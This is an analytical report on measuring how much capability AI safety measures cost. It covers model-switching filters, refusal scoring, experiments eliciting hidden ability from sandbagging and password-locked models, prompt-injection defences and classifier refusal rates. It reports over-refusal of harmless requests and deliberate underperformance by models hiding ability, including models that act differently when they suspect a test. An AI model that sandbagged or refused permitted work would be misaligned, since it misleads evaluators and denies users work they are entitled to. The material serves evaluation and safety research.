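When Anthropic tested Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, it counted successes in trials that fell back to another model. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, with 20.9% of trials switching to Opus 4.8 for the rest of the task. Anthropic doesn't say how many of those trials succeeded. If all of them did, counting them as failures would lower the score to 63.4%. The highest possible score under that rule is 79.1%, the share of trials without a fallback. Outsiders could calculate the exact score, instead of this 16-point range, if they had the success rate for the fallback trials.

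Fable 5's loss on this test is also larger than the fallback rate alone can explain. Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%, only 5.3 points below Mythos 5. If the flagged tasks had been typical, falling back to Opus 4.8 on 20.9% of all tasks would have lowered the score by about 1.1 points, but Fable 5 scored 3.7 points below Mythos 5. The filters may flag tasks on which Mythos 5 has an unusually large lead, changing models partway through a task may hurt performance, or the extra loss could be chance.

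### What happens when refused items are dropped

Leaving refusals out of the score can make a real loss look like a gain. In the example above, suppose the safety measure also lowers the model's success rate by 5 points on every kind of question. The model solves 540 of the 600 easy questions and 90 of the 200 hard ones it answers, for a score of 630 out of 800, or 78.8%. The baseline scored 77% on the full test. The safeguarded model seems slightly better because it skipped half of the hard questions.

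A tester can fix this by scoring the baseline on the same 800 questions. The baseline solves 670 of them, or 83.8%, and the 5-point loss reappears. This comparison still gives no information about the 200 blocked questions. It can also mislead if the filter checks answers as well as questions, because the filter may block a correct chemistry answer and let a vague, wrong one through. The model would then look less able than it is on the remaining questions.

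*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports scores both with refusals counted as wrong and with refusals left out, and notes that the refused questions were "not uniformly hard". Leaving refusals out always gives the higher score. That score overstates the model's ability if the refused questions were mostly hard and understates it if they were mostly easy, so the tester has to find out which they were.

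*JudgeSense* (2026), a study of AI graders, describes the same problem in statistical terms. When a change in wording can affect which items a model answers, comparing only the answered items is biased. *JudgeSense* therefore adds worst-case bounds, calculated by counting every missing answer first as wrong and then as right. For the safeguarded model with intact ability, the bounds are 67% and 87%. The range is wide because the test reveals little about ability when a fifth of the answers are missing. AI graders can also cause gaps. One grader in the study declined a quarter of the items in one task, while another declined none of them.

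Dropping refusals before scoring can also hide which users lose the most. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) makes this point about tests for social bias. If a model refuses one group of people more often than another and the tester drops the refusals, no analysis of the remaining answers can recover the difference. The same would apply to a filter that blocks biologists more often than accountants.

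Sometimes a developer's results leave out a whole benchmark. Anthropic gives no separate result for Fable 5 on ProgramBench, in which a model has to rebuild a program from its compiled version, and explains that the cybersecurity filters block that kind of task. Mythos 5 scored 84–93% on it, depending on the number of working sessions allowed. The omission is understandable, but anyone who averages the gaps between the two models over the benchmarks that list both will miss a task on which the filters have a large effect.

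### Experiments with known hidden ability

With an ordinary model, a tester who fails to bring out an ability can't know whether the model has it. Researchers have therefore prepared models whose hidden ability they know in advance. Greenblatt and colleagues used password-locked models, which answer well when the prompt contains a password and otherwise answer like a much weaker model. The score with the password shows how much ability there is to find, and the tester then tries to reach that score without the password.

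The main experiments covered 3,837 programming problems, 12,500 maths problems, 3,726 exercises in explaining what is wrong with code, and 15,439 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. On the tasks with long answers, training on a single correct demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries much less information than a full solution.

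The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. After training on demonstrations from a weaker model, the locked model outperformed that model but often scored far below what it achieved with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which requires a way to recognise correct answers but no demonstrations. It recovered most of the hidden ability on the two coding tasks but did worse on maths, where the locked model rarely produced a correct answer that training could reward.

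*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared several elicitation methods on models with hidden abilities in multiple-choice questions and programming. Some models had an added defence called circuit-breaking, which disrupts the model's internal activity. According to a summary in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), prompting and further training could both bring out hidden ability, but only training worked on programming. Steering, which makes a fixed change to the model's internal activity, failed.

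Le and colleagues then found a form of steering that works. They set part of the model's internal activity to the value it has when the model answers honestly, rather than adding to that activity. On eleven password-locked models, with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, this recovered 94% to 101% of the gap between the locked and unlocked scores on multiple-choice questions, about as much as further training did. On three locked models released with *The Elicitation Game*, it recovered 99%, 94% and 44%. It recovered nothing from models with circuit-breaking.

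This method needs access to the weights and an example of the model's honest state. In the main experiments, that example came from using the password, which a real tester wouldn't have. A tester with the weights of both the baseline and the safeguarded model might be able to use the baseline instead, but that would need its own test.

Further training is still the most widely adopted approach, according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (November 2026). But in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) found that some ability can stay hidden through both prompting and moderate further training. They also found that the same training cut an unaltered model's score from 71% to 32%, so a tester needs to give the baseline model that training too.

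### A blind test of the testers

In these experiments, the researchers knew that each model was hiding something. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set a harder task in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (sandbagging means deliberate underperformance). One team from the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models, two of which hid some of their ability. A second team had to identify the sandbagging models without knowing how many there were.

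The testers first had 160 person-hours to read answers, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity. They classified only one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three harmless models and judged one of the two models that were hiding ability fit for release. Prompting misled them most, because seemingly irrelevant prompts, such as Bible verses, sometimes raised the scores of harmless models as much as those of models hiding ability. One harmless model looked suspicious because it was a small model padded to look larger, so the testers expected more of it.

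With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, the testers got two out of five right. They did not have time to train every model on every task. Later analysis showed that training on one correct demonstration restored the full performance of both models that were hiding ability.

But training also improved some harmless models, one of them by 10 points on GPQA Diamond. Most models rose to almost 100% on a noughts-and-crosses task because the opponent always played the same way and they could copy the moves in the demonstration. Training can also exaggerate how much a model was hiding. One of the two models gained about 35 points on a set of security exercises, although the equivalent of its password unlocked only 13.

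Someone checking a claim that a safety measure doesn't reduce capability has an advantage over these testers, because any such check starts with the original model's scores as a baseline. The rules of the game forbade the testers to identify the original models and compare scores with them.

### What a failed elicitation proves

A tester with access to both the baseline and the safeguarded model can give them the same training and measure the gap between them before and after. Suppose the baseline rises from 80% to 84% and the safeguarded model from 70% to 83%, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to 1. About 4 points of the safeguarded model's gain are the ordinary effect of training, since the baseline gained as much. The other 9 are either ability it had not been showing or ability it relearned. If a single demonstration produced the gain, the ability was more likely there already, at least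 for a broad skill such as programming. If it took thousands of demonstrations, it is hard to tell.

If the gap stays at 10 points, the tester has shown that these methods did not recover the missing performance with this budget. The ability may be gone, or a better method might still find it. Taylor and colleagues barred harmless models from losing more than 5 points on any task in their game, because there was no reliable way to verify that a model had lost an ability and was not hiding it.

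A failure to recover the ability is stronger evidence that it is lost if the method has already worked on a similar model with known hidden ability and didn't damage the baseline. The evidence is weaker if the demonstrations were poor or the tester could only write prompts, which is all that most outsiders can do with a closed model. A model that suspects it is being tested may also behave differently than it would with customers, and NAAIMES warns that a model can suspect this without mentioning it.

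The safeguarded model scored 10 points lower as delivered, whether it lost the ability or just didn't show it. A developer that says the ability is still there should be able to name a prompt or setting that brings it out, so the tester can rerun both models with it.

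## Did the claims hold when outsiders had the weights?

Outsiders used released weights to test StruQ and SecAlign, two defences against prompt injection. In this attack, someone hides an instruction in a web page or document so that a model reading it obeys the attacker instead of the user. Overlapping groups of researchers at UC Berkeley and Meta developed the defences and released the defended models. Both methods train a model on documents with planted instructions. StruQ trains it to answer the user's request, while SecAlign also shows it the answer the attacker wanted and trains it to prefer the answer to the user's request.

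### A loss that the reference model hid

*SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) reported that defended models had "similar utility" to undefended ones. The main evidence came from 805 general prompts, on which an AI grader compared each model's answers with those of davinci003, an older OpenAI model. The undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, won more than 70% of comparisons. The SecAlign version did no worse, and the StruQ version's win rate was about 4.5 percentage points lower.

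In *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) downloaded the same models and compared them directly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They also ran two tests with known answers: OpenPromptInjection, which covers seven language tasks such as spam detection and summarisation, and MMLU-PI, a sample of MMLU questions.

| Test | Undefended | StruQ | SecAlign |
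|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against the undefended model (805 prompts) | 50% would be a tie | 21.6% | 36.4% |
| OpenPromptInjection (700 items) | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| MMLU-PI (200 items) | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.34 |

With 805 prompts, chance can move a win rate by about 3.5 points either way, so both defended models clearly lost. The losses of 11 and 17 points on OpenPromptInjection are also too large to be due to chance. The MMLU-PI losses are less certain. An unpaired 95% interval for a 10-point loss on 200 items runs from almost zero to about 20 points, though a paired test would probably narrow it.

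A weak reference model explains only part of the disagreement. If Llama-3-8B-Instruct beat davinci003 75% of the time, then under the Bradley-Terry formula a model that wins 36.4% of votes against Llama should beat davinci003 only 63% of the time. A 12-point drop would have been detectable with 805 prompts, but Chen and colleagues saw no drop. The most likely reason is that a single strength score for each model doesn't describe how the grader chooses. The grader may prefer both Llama versions to a poor answer about equally often, but favor one over the other when comparing them directly.

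The *SecAlign* paper itself contained signs of a capability loss. When a grader compared the defended models with the undefended one on 9,100 prompts, SecAlign won 46.6% of the comparisons and StruQ won 18.9%. On MMLU, SecAlign lowered one model's score by 2.2 points and another's by 3.2. Chen and colleagues reported these figures openly, but "similar utility" is accurate only for readers who would accept a 3-point loss.

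### How much of the loss came from the defence

Jia and colleagues repeated their tests on a different set of models and found smaller losses. These models all started from the raw Llama-3-8B, before Meta had trained it to follow instructions. The baseline was a version that the defences' developers had trained on ordinary examples without planted instructions. Compared with this baseline, StruQ scored 4 points lower on OpenPromptInjection and 3 lower on MMLU-PI, and SecAlign scored 4 and 5 lower. In direct comparisons with the baseline, StruQ won 48% and SecAlign 55%. Accuracy was lower in all four cases, so a small loss is likely, but 200 items are too few to establish a loss of 3 points.

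Both sets of results can be right because they use different baselines. Someone who would otherwise use Llama-3-8B-Instruct loses 10 points or more by switching to a defended version. Much of that loss probably comes from the training examples, not from learning to ignore planted instructions. The example answers came from davinci003, the old model that also served as the reference, so training on them pulled a good model towards the answers of a worse one. The twin had learned from the same kind of examples, which would explain the small gap between it and the defended version.

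The test conditions may also have made the loss look larger than it was. The undefended twin scored 42% on MMLU-PI, while what appears to be the same model scored 65.3% on the full MMLU in the *SecAlign* paper. A random sample of 200 questions would rarely be off by more than 7 points, so most of the 23-point difference must come from how the two groups asked or scored the questions. SecAlign's developers warn that performance can drop unpredictably if a tester departs from the prompt format used in training. A mismatch of that kind could exaggerate the loss if it hurts the defended models more than the undefended ones.

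### The developers' second attempt

The developers later reached a similar conclusion. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, applied SecAlign to the much larger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and found "significant utility degradation", which was greatest on tasks that involve tools. On AgentDojo, a set of 97 such tasks, the share the model completed fell from 59.8% to 6.2%.

They traced part of this to SecAlign's training, which had always put the planted instruction at the end of the document, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In AgentDojo the user's request comes last, after a list of standing instructions, and the model often gave an empty response. General chat prompts with a single instruction would not have exposed this problem.

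Meta-SecAlign, the new version, puts about half of the planted instructions at the beginning and replaces the davinci003 answers with the undefended model's own answers. With either change alone, the model completed 15.5% of AgentDojo tasks, and with both it completed 84.5%. With answers from GPT-5, a stronger model, it completed only 57.7%, which suggests that example answers do less damage when they resemble the model's own writing.

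The 70B model lost at most 2.7 points on any of eight tests of ordinary performance, but some of these tests support a claim of no capability loss much more strongly than others. Its score fell by 0.4 points on MMLU and 0.1 on MMLU-Pro. Both have more than 12,000 questions, so a loss of 2 points on general knowledge is very unlikely. The 2.7-point loss was on WASP, a web browsing test with 37 tasks, and amounts to one task. Even if only 10% of tasks had different outcomes with and without the safety measure, a test with 37 tasks could be expected to rule out only losses above about 13 points.

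The defended model scored almost 25 points higher on AgentDojo than the undefended model, a gain that is hard to credit to a security measure. Chen and colleagues found in the logs that the undefended model often failed to call a tool or kept repeating calls, and they don't know why the training fixed this. A malfunctioning baseline could hide a real loss of capability. On three other models, the defended version completed one or two fewer AgentDojo tasks than the original. Across all reported tests of those three models, the score fell in 15 of 21 comparisons and rose in 4, with an average loss of 0.9 points. The defense probably does reduce capability slightly, so "almost no cost" is a fair description.

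Outsiders can check much of this, because the developers released the weights of an 8B and a 70B version and put the AgentDojo logs for the 70B model and its baseline in a public repository. But a rerun can still fail to test the claim. *DefenseComposer* (2026) ran the 8B version on 40 harmless AgentDojo tasks, and the model completed 2. The undefended model also completed only 2, partly because it wrote out a plan where the software required a command in a fixed format. With scores this low, a defence that halved the model's success rate would have changed the result by only one task.

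### GPT-4o-mini and PromptGuard

Jia and colleagues also tested GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI trained to give the developer's and user's instructions priority over text in documents. It scored 0.71 on OpenPromptInjection and 0.73 on MMLU-PI, and they concluded that it "maintains utility". Those scores show that the model is useful, but neither they nor its lead over Llama's 0.65 can show whether the training reduced its capability, because OpenAI has not released a version without that training. If that version would have scored 0.80 on OpenPromptInjection, for example, the training lowered the score by 0.09.

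PromptGuard, from Meta, is a small model that reads incoming text and flags prompt injections. A common measure for such detectors is the AUC, the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher danger score than a randomly chosen clean text. PromptGuard had a high AUC of 0.92 on OpenPromptInjection, but it flagged 89% of the clean texts.

Both figures can be true because the AUC measures only the order of the scores, while a detector also needs a threshold. If most clean texts score 0.8 and most attacks score 0.9, the order is nearly perfect, but a threshold of 0.5 flags everything. If a service refused every flagged text, and the flags fell evenly on items the model could and couldn't solve, a model that answers 65% of the items correctly would drop to about 7%. On MMLU-PI, PromptGuard had an AUC of 0.75 and flagged 84% of clean texts. Because Meta released the weights,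 a user can raise the threshold, but the detector will then miss more attacks. A developer who claims that a detector doesn't reduce capability therefore has to state the threshold used.

### The safety tax in reasoning models

The largest measured losses come from reasoning models. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with an open one, s1.1-32B, which reasoning training had made much better at maths and science but also much more willing to answer harmful questions. They trained copies of it for five passes over about 1,000 safety examples, and compared two sets of examples. In SafeChain, the model reasons at length about why a request is harmful before refusing. In DirectRefusal, which Huang and colleagues put together, the reasoning is always "I should not answer this question!"

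| Model | AIME24 (maths) | GPQA (science) | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B, the baseline | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |

DirectRefusal made the model very safe but erased everything it had gained from reasoning training. SafeChain improved safety less but also reduced accuracy much less. Accuracy fell about a quarter of a point for each point SafeChain took off the harmful-answer rate, compared with half a point for DirectRefusal.

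The averages are less precise than they look because AIME24, with 30 problems, counts as much as MATH-500, with 500. One AIME24 problem moves the average by 1.1 points. The SafeChain loss is still very likely real, since the model solved 21 fewer MATH-500 problems and 14 fewer GPQA questions. This loss contradicts SafeChain's developers, who had reported that their data could even improve reasoning on some tests.

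The most natural explanation for why training on short refusals reduces capability more is that the model learns to stop thinking after one sentence, which would badly hurt it on competition problems. Huang and colleagues didn't test this. If it is right, some of the ability may still be there, and a prompt that makes the model reason for longer might bring it back. SafeChain training lowered the GPQA score of another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, by only 1 point. Huang and colleagues conjecture that the SafeChain examples, which a larger DeepSeek model wrote, resembled what the smaller model would have written anyway. The smaller model also became only slightly safer, with harmful answers falling from 50.7% to 42.1%. A third model, LIMO-32B, lost 8 points on GPQA after SafeChain training and became no safer.

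The experiment had no comparison model trained on 1,000 harmless examples of the same length, so it is hard to say how much of the loss comes from safety and how much from any heavy retraining on text the model wouldn't have written.

### Rewriting the safety examples

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* tests the idea that unfamiliar text causes the damage. In its method, DGR, the model to be trained first rewrites each safety example in its own words. Software then discards rewrites that are too long or that comment on the rewriting task, and restores the originals. The baseline, s1.1-7B, averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests.

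| Safety examples | After training on the originals | After training on the rewrites | Loss remaining, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 9.1 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 13.7 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 15.5 |

The refusals stayed nearly as effective, so most of the capability loss with DirectRefusal came from how the examples were written, not from refusal itself. But rewriting may also have lengthened the one-sentence reasoning, so the loss may have come from the original examples' unfamiliar style, their shortness, or both. Losses of 9 to 16 points remain after rewriting, and DGR claims only to reduce the loss.

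A variant in the same paper came closer to removing the capability loss. When the researchers trained only a small set of added weights on the rewritten DirectRefusal examples, the model averaged 59.2%, slightly above the baseline, and gave safe answers to 98.7% of harmful requests. It lost 0.5 points on MMLU-Pro, by far the largest of the four tests. If only one of the two models were right on 14% of the questions, the rate Singh found on MMLU, MMLU-Pro's 12,032 questions would be enough to rule out a 2-point loss.

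Among these remedies, that result best supports a claim of no lost capability, but there is some reason for caution because the baseline scored only 28.7% on MMLU-Pro. That is half the score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary model of the same size. The researchers allowed 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) for reasoning and answer together, and the limit probably cut many answers off. If so, the test mostly measured whether the models finished within the limit.

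Results also seem to vary a good deal between training runs. Two of the DGR experiments appear to share a condition, training on 600 DirectRefusal examples without rewriting, but the model's accuracy afterward was 16.4% in one and 29.0% in the other. A difference of about 13 points between nominally identical runs would far exceed the 3.4 points that rewriting gained on STAR-1.

These models also began to refuse harmless requests. The baseline refused none of XSTest's safe prompts, but after training on the original DirectRefusal or STAR-1 examples it refused about half of them. An average over maths and science tests does not measure these refusals.

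### Checking a claim to have eliminated the tax

Sun and colleagues make a stronger claim for SAVeR², the method that adjusts each training step to protect reasoning. They write that it effectively eliminates the safety tax, and they specify most of what is needed to test that. The safety measure is SAVeR² training, the baseline is the same model before that training, the tasks are five public benchmarks, and the mix is a plain average of the five scores. They give no margin, so I use 2 points.

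The average scores largely support the claim. The average rose by 1.5 points for the model with 1.5 billion weights, fell by 0.7 for the 7B model and rose by 0.5 for the 14B model. But AIME24 counts for a fifth of the average and has only 30 problems. The 14B model solved one more AIME24 problem after the change, which added 0.7 points to its average. Without that problem, its average would have fallen slightly.

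The individual tests for the 7B model are less reassuring.

| Test | Items | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 30 | 56.7% | 56.7% | None |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 92.8% | 93.1% | About 1 more solved |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 164 | 89.6% | 90.2% | 1 more solved |
| LiveCodeBench (competition programming) | 166 | 39.8% | 33.7% | 10 fewer solved |
| MMLU | Not stated | 48.6% | 50.4% | Gain of 1.8 points |

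One model's 6-point loss on LiveCodeBench is three times the 2-point margin. At 14% discordance, its 90% interval runs from about 1 to 11 points, so the data don't support a claim that the loss is under 2 points. They don't firmly establish a loss either, because chance alone would produce a gap this large about 4% of the time, and one such result among five benchmarks isn't very surprising. The other two models solved one and two more LiveCodeBench problems than before. According to the sample-size formula, LiveCodeBench's 166 items can be expected to rule out only losses above about 7 points.

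Sun and colleagues also trained the 7B model without the step that protects reasoning. The model solved 66 LiveCodeBench problems before any safety training, 54 after training without the step, and 56 after training with it. The step therefore recovered little of the drop, whatever caused it.

The clearest evidence against the claim is the 14B model's 3.1-point loss on MMLU. If Sun and colleagues ran the full set of about 14,000 questions, that loss is real and exceeds the 2-point margin. The largest model, with 671 billion weights, lost 1.3 points, which would pass. So the claim holds for the average but fails for general knowledge in one of the four models. An outsider could reach this verdict from the published scores, but would need per-item outputs to settle the LiveCodeBench question.

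The same safety data can reduce capability by very different amounts when different teams use it. Training on STAR-1 examples lowered s1.1-7B's score by 17 points in the DGR experiments, but lowered the score of DeepSeek's 7B model by only 4 points in Sun and colleagues' comparison. The tests and settings also differed, so a developer can't treat either number as STAR-1's general effect on capability.

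### Filtering the training data

All of these measures change a model that has already learned its skills. A developer can instead remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats and others on unfiltered data. They observed no loss on unrelated capabilities from the filtering.

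The design suits a claim that filtering doesn't reduce capability, because the unfiltered model differs from the filtered one only in the filtering, unlike an earlier version or a different product. The researchers released both models, so anyone with a modest computing budget can rerun the comparison on their own tests. Outsiders should check what counts as "unrelated", however, because a filter that removes text about dangerous viruses may also remove text that a vaccine researcher needs. They should add legitimate virology questions and report those results separately.

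The alternative is to remove the knowledge after training, which is often called unlearning. To have a baseline, the developer only has to keep a copy of the model from before the removal. But unlearning changes weights that other skills also use, and it can damage those skills severely. SCRUB, which began as an unlearning method, reduced a model's GSM8K score to zero in the *SafeTune* experiments.

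Knowledge removed by unlearning also tends to return. In *Deep Ignorance*, models trained on filtered data withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as the post-training methods tested. They could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

Evidence on filtering is harder to get for the largest models. Training an unfiltered twin of a 6.9-billion-weight model is affordable, but few developers would train a frontier model a second time just to measure how much capability a filter removed. They would have to compare smaller pairs of models and argue that the result carries over to the frontier model. Outsiders could check the comparison, but not whether it holds at the larger scale.

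## What did outsiders find when the safety measure was a filter?

A filter usually runs on the developer's servers in front of a closed model, so outsiders can send it requests but cannot switch it off. Anthropic's filters are the best-documented case. The company has published figures on their drawbacks since 2025, and several testing firms measured Fable 5 before and after Anthropic tightened a filter in July 2026.

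### Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two filters that Anthropic built against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving dangerous help. One filter reads the user's request, and the other reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway. Anthropic trained both on examples that a language model wrote from a constitution, a list of allowed and forbidden topics.

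A prototype filter was hard to break but refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Sharma and colleagues then expanded the list of harmless topics, reset the thresholds and used a smaller model as the filter. In an automated test, the improved filters cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to less than 5%. The improved filters also raised the refusal rate on 5,000 Claude.ai conversations by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model.

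The rise in refusals was almost certainly real, although Anthropic wrote that it was not statistically significant. A rise of 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations is 19 extra refusals, and Anthropic appears to have compared the two refusal rates as if they came from separate samples. If both configurations handled the same conversations, a paired comparison is more sensitive, because a filter can add refusals but has almost no way to remove them. If all 19 changes were new refusals, such a result would occur by chance about once in 500,000 tries. The rise was also small, with a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 0.6 points, and that interval is better evidence that the filter adds few refusals than the lack of significance is.

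The average doesn't show how much the effect differed between users. The filters wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU but 26.05% of the graduate-level chemistry questions in GPQA. They had no fallback, so a research chemist could have lost about a quarter of the answers while most other customers noticed nothing.

### The successor's lower refusal rate

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a less compute-intensive two-step filter of the same kind as the one on Claude Opus 5. A probe checks every exchange using almost no extra compute and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate filter model, which reads the request and the answer together. Anthropic ran the system in shadow mode for a month on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, recording what it would have blocked without blocking anything. It would have refused 0.05% of queries.

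Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the earlier 0.38%, which makes the refusal rate look almost eight times lower, but their results table shows a smaller improvement.

| System | Computing cost, with the older design at 100 | Refusals on live traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate filters for request and answer | 100 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% |
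| Small filter first, larger one if needed | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, filter if needed | 3.5 | 0.050% |

In this comparison, refusals fell by about a third, and two intermediate designs refused less than the final one. The older design in the table is a version that Anthropic tuned to refuse 0.1% of a public set of chats. Much of the difference between 0.38% and 0.073% therefore probably comes from tuning, the topics covered and the traffic rather than the new design.

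The 0.38% also seems to be a share of conversations, while the 0.05% is a share of queries. If refusals fell at random on 0.05% of queries, about 0.4% of eight-query conversations would contain a refusal, which is close to the old 0.38%.

The saving in computing is better supported. If the older design adds 23.7% to the computing needed, a system that adds 3.5% as much adds about 0.8%. That is consistent with the estimate of roughly 1% that *Exstill* (2026), a paper on AI chips, attributes to Anthropic.

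### What private traffic hides

Outsiders could not check any of the traffic figures, because the conversations belong to Anthropic's customers and a tester's own requests will not have the same mix of topics. They also could not tell how many of the 19 extra refusals were mistakes. Anthropic later described them as refusals of harmless queries, but the sample was random traffic, which may include a few requests that the filter correctly blocked.

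A tester can send requests already known to be harmless. *BioFirewall* (2026), a study of screening for dangerous biological designs, asked Claude models to judge both toxin sequences and harmless ones, and counted how often each model refused to engage at all.

| Model | Refused, toxins | Refused, harmless sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
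| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |

Sonnet 5 refused almost six times as many harmless sequences as Opus 4.8 but only slightly more toxins. These refusals could come from a filter or from the model's training. Few customers send sequences, so the figures cannot replace a refusal rate measured on real traffic. But another laboratory could repeat the test without seeing anyone's conversations.

### Fable 5 against Mythos 5

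Fable 5's filters cover far more than the earlier ones, so any loss of capability they cause should be easier to see. Some of that loss is deliberate. When Anthropic set Fable 5 to block flagged requests instead of passing them on, the model made no progress on tests of cyberattack skills.

Fable 5 lost more points on Terminal-Bench 2.1 than its fallback rate of 20.9% would explain. It scored 84.3%, which is 2.6 points below the 86.9% it would have scored if the flagged trials had been typical. Anthropic ran each of the 89 tasks five times, so the shortfall is about 12 of 445 trials.

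The filters may flag the tasks on which Mythos 5 is furthest ahead of Opus 4.8. For this to explain the whole 3.7-point gap between Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Mythos 5 would have to lead Opus 4.8 by about 18 points on the flagged tasks and 2 points on the others. That is plausible, because Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 scores far above Opus 4.8 at writing exploits, and a cybersecurity filter will tend to flag the tasks closest to that skill.

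A tester could measure any damage from changing models partway through a task by running Opus 4.8 from the start on the tasks that Fable 5's filters flag.

Chance could explain the rest of the shortfall, or even all of it. If every task were equally hard, the shortfall would have a standard error of about 2.1 points from repeated runs alone. The error would be smaller if the models reliably pass some tasks and reliably fail others, but a shortfall of 2.6 points would still not be very surprising. If the filters flag the same tasks every time, the 93 or so fallback trials also come from only about 19 tasks, and a different set of 89 tasks could give a quite different gap.

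Anthropic's scores therefore make a real loss on command-line work likely, but they don't show how large it is. Each model's success rate on each task, for all three models, would show how much comes from the choice of flagged tasks and how much from the switch between models.

### How often the filters stepped in

None of the outside firms could test Mythos 5, so they measured how often the filters were triggered. They could not count the effects of an early limit on AI development work because the limit was invisible to users. A tester using the API can distinguish the filters' effects from those of the model's own training, because only a refusal by a safety filter triggers the fallback, according to the documentation of Inspect, UK AISI's testing software.

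Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking firm that had access before the release, ran Fable 5 with the fallback on. It recorded fallbacks in about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests, and most of them were on science questions. The rate was only 2% on GDPval-AA, the firm's test of office work.

| Measured on | Share with a fallback or refusal |
|---|---|
| GDPval-AA, office work | 2% of tasks |
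| Customers' use, according to Anthropic | Under 5% of sessions |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | About 8% of tasks |
| Humanity's Last Exam, hard academic questions | 9% of questions |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, according to Anthropic | 20.9% of trials |
| Agents' Last Exam, long professional tasks | About 35% of tasks |

The news site The Decoder compared the 8% with Anthropic's 5%. The two figures do not conflict, because a benchmark contains far more graduate-level science than ordinary use does, and because the 8% counts tasks while the 5% counts sessions. The outside figures neither confirm nor refute the 5%, since only Anthropic can count sessions. But they show that the average is a poor guide for a customer whose work resembles one of the lower rows.

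A high fallback rate doesn't necessarily mean a large loss. On Humanity's Last Exam, Fable 5 scored 53%, about 7 points above Opus 4.8, even though Opus 4.8 answered 9% of the questions in its place. If those questions were typical, Fable 5's lead on the rest was about 7.7 points, and the fallback lowered its score by only 0.7 points. Customers still pay for rerouted requests.

### Vals AI's two scores for one test

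The testing firm Vals AI found a much larger effect on GPQA Diamond, a set of biology, chemistry and physics questions. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) gives a score of 93.18% with Opus 4.8 as the fallback. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when Vals AI counted refusals as failures, the score dropped to 55.56% and the ranking fell from second to 94th.

The difference between the two scores is the 37.6% of questions that the filters flagged and Opus 4.8 answered correctly. Some or all of the 6.8% of questions answered wrongly may also have been flagged, so the filters flagged between 37.6% and 44.4% of the questions, and Opus 4.8 got at least 85% of those right.

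Anthropic reports a score of 94.1% for Mythos 5 on GPQA Diamond. With the fallback to Opus 4.8, the score was 93.18%, and the difference of about 1 point is within the margin of error. A company on the API's default settings, which give no fallback, would have lost almost 39 points. The fallback did so well partly because the test is easy for current models, and Anthropic calls it saturated. The 93.18% is therefore weak evidence that Opus 4.8 would serve a chemist with a harder problem as well as Mythos 5 would.

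The choice of rule made little difference on the Vals Index, which combines business tasks. Fable 5 scored 75.14% with the fallback and 74.92% with refusals counted as failures.

Vals AI's scores can't be compared directly with Anthropic's on every test. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Vals AI measured 80.52% for Fable 5 with the fallback on, while Anthropic reported 84.3%. The two used different effort settings and probably different software. Their scores for the same product differ by 3.8 points, about as much as Anthropic's published scores for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Comparing Vals AI's Fable 5 score with Anthropic's 88.0% for Mythos 5 would therefore roughly double the apparent loss.

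### Long tasks and security repairs

A group at UC Berkeley leads Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks from 55 industries, with funding from the data company Snorkel AI. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports a pass rate of 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 handled alone and 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over. Claude Code, the Anthropic software that ran the tasks, recorded the switch in a separate log entry rather than in the answer, so the testers had to search the logs to sort the tasks.

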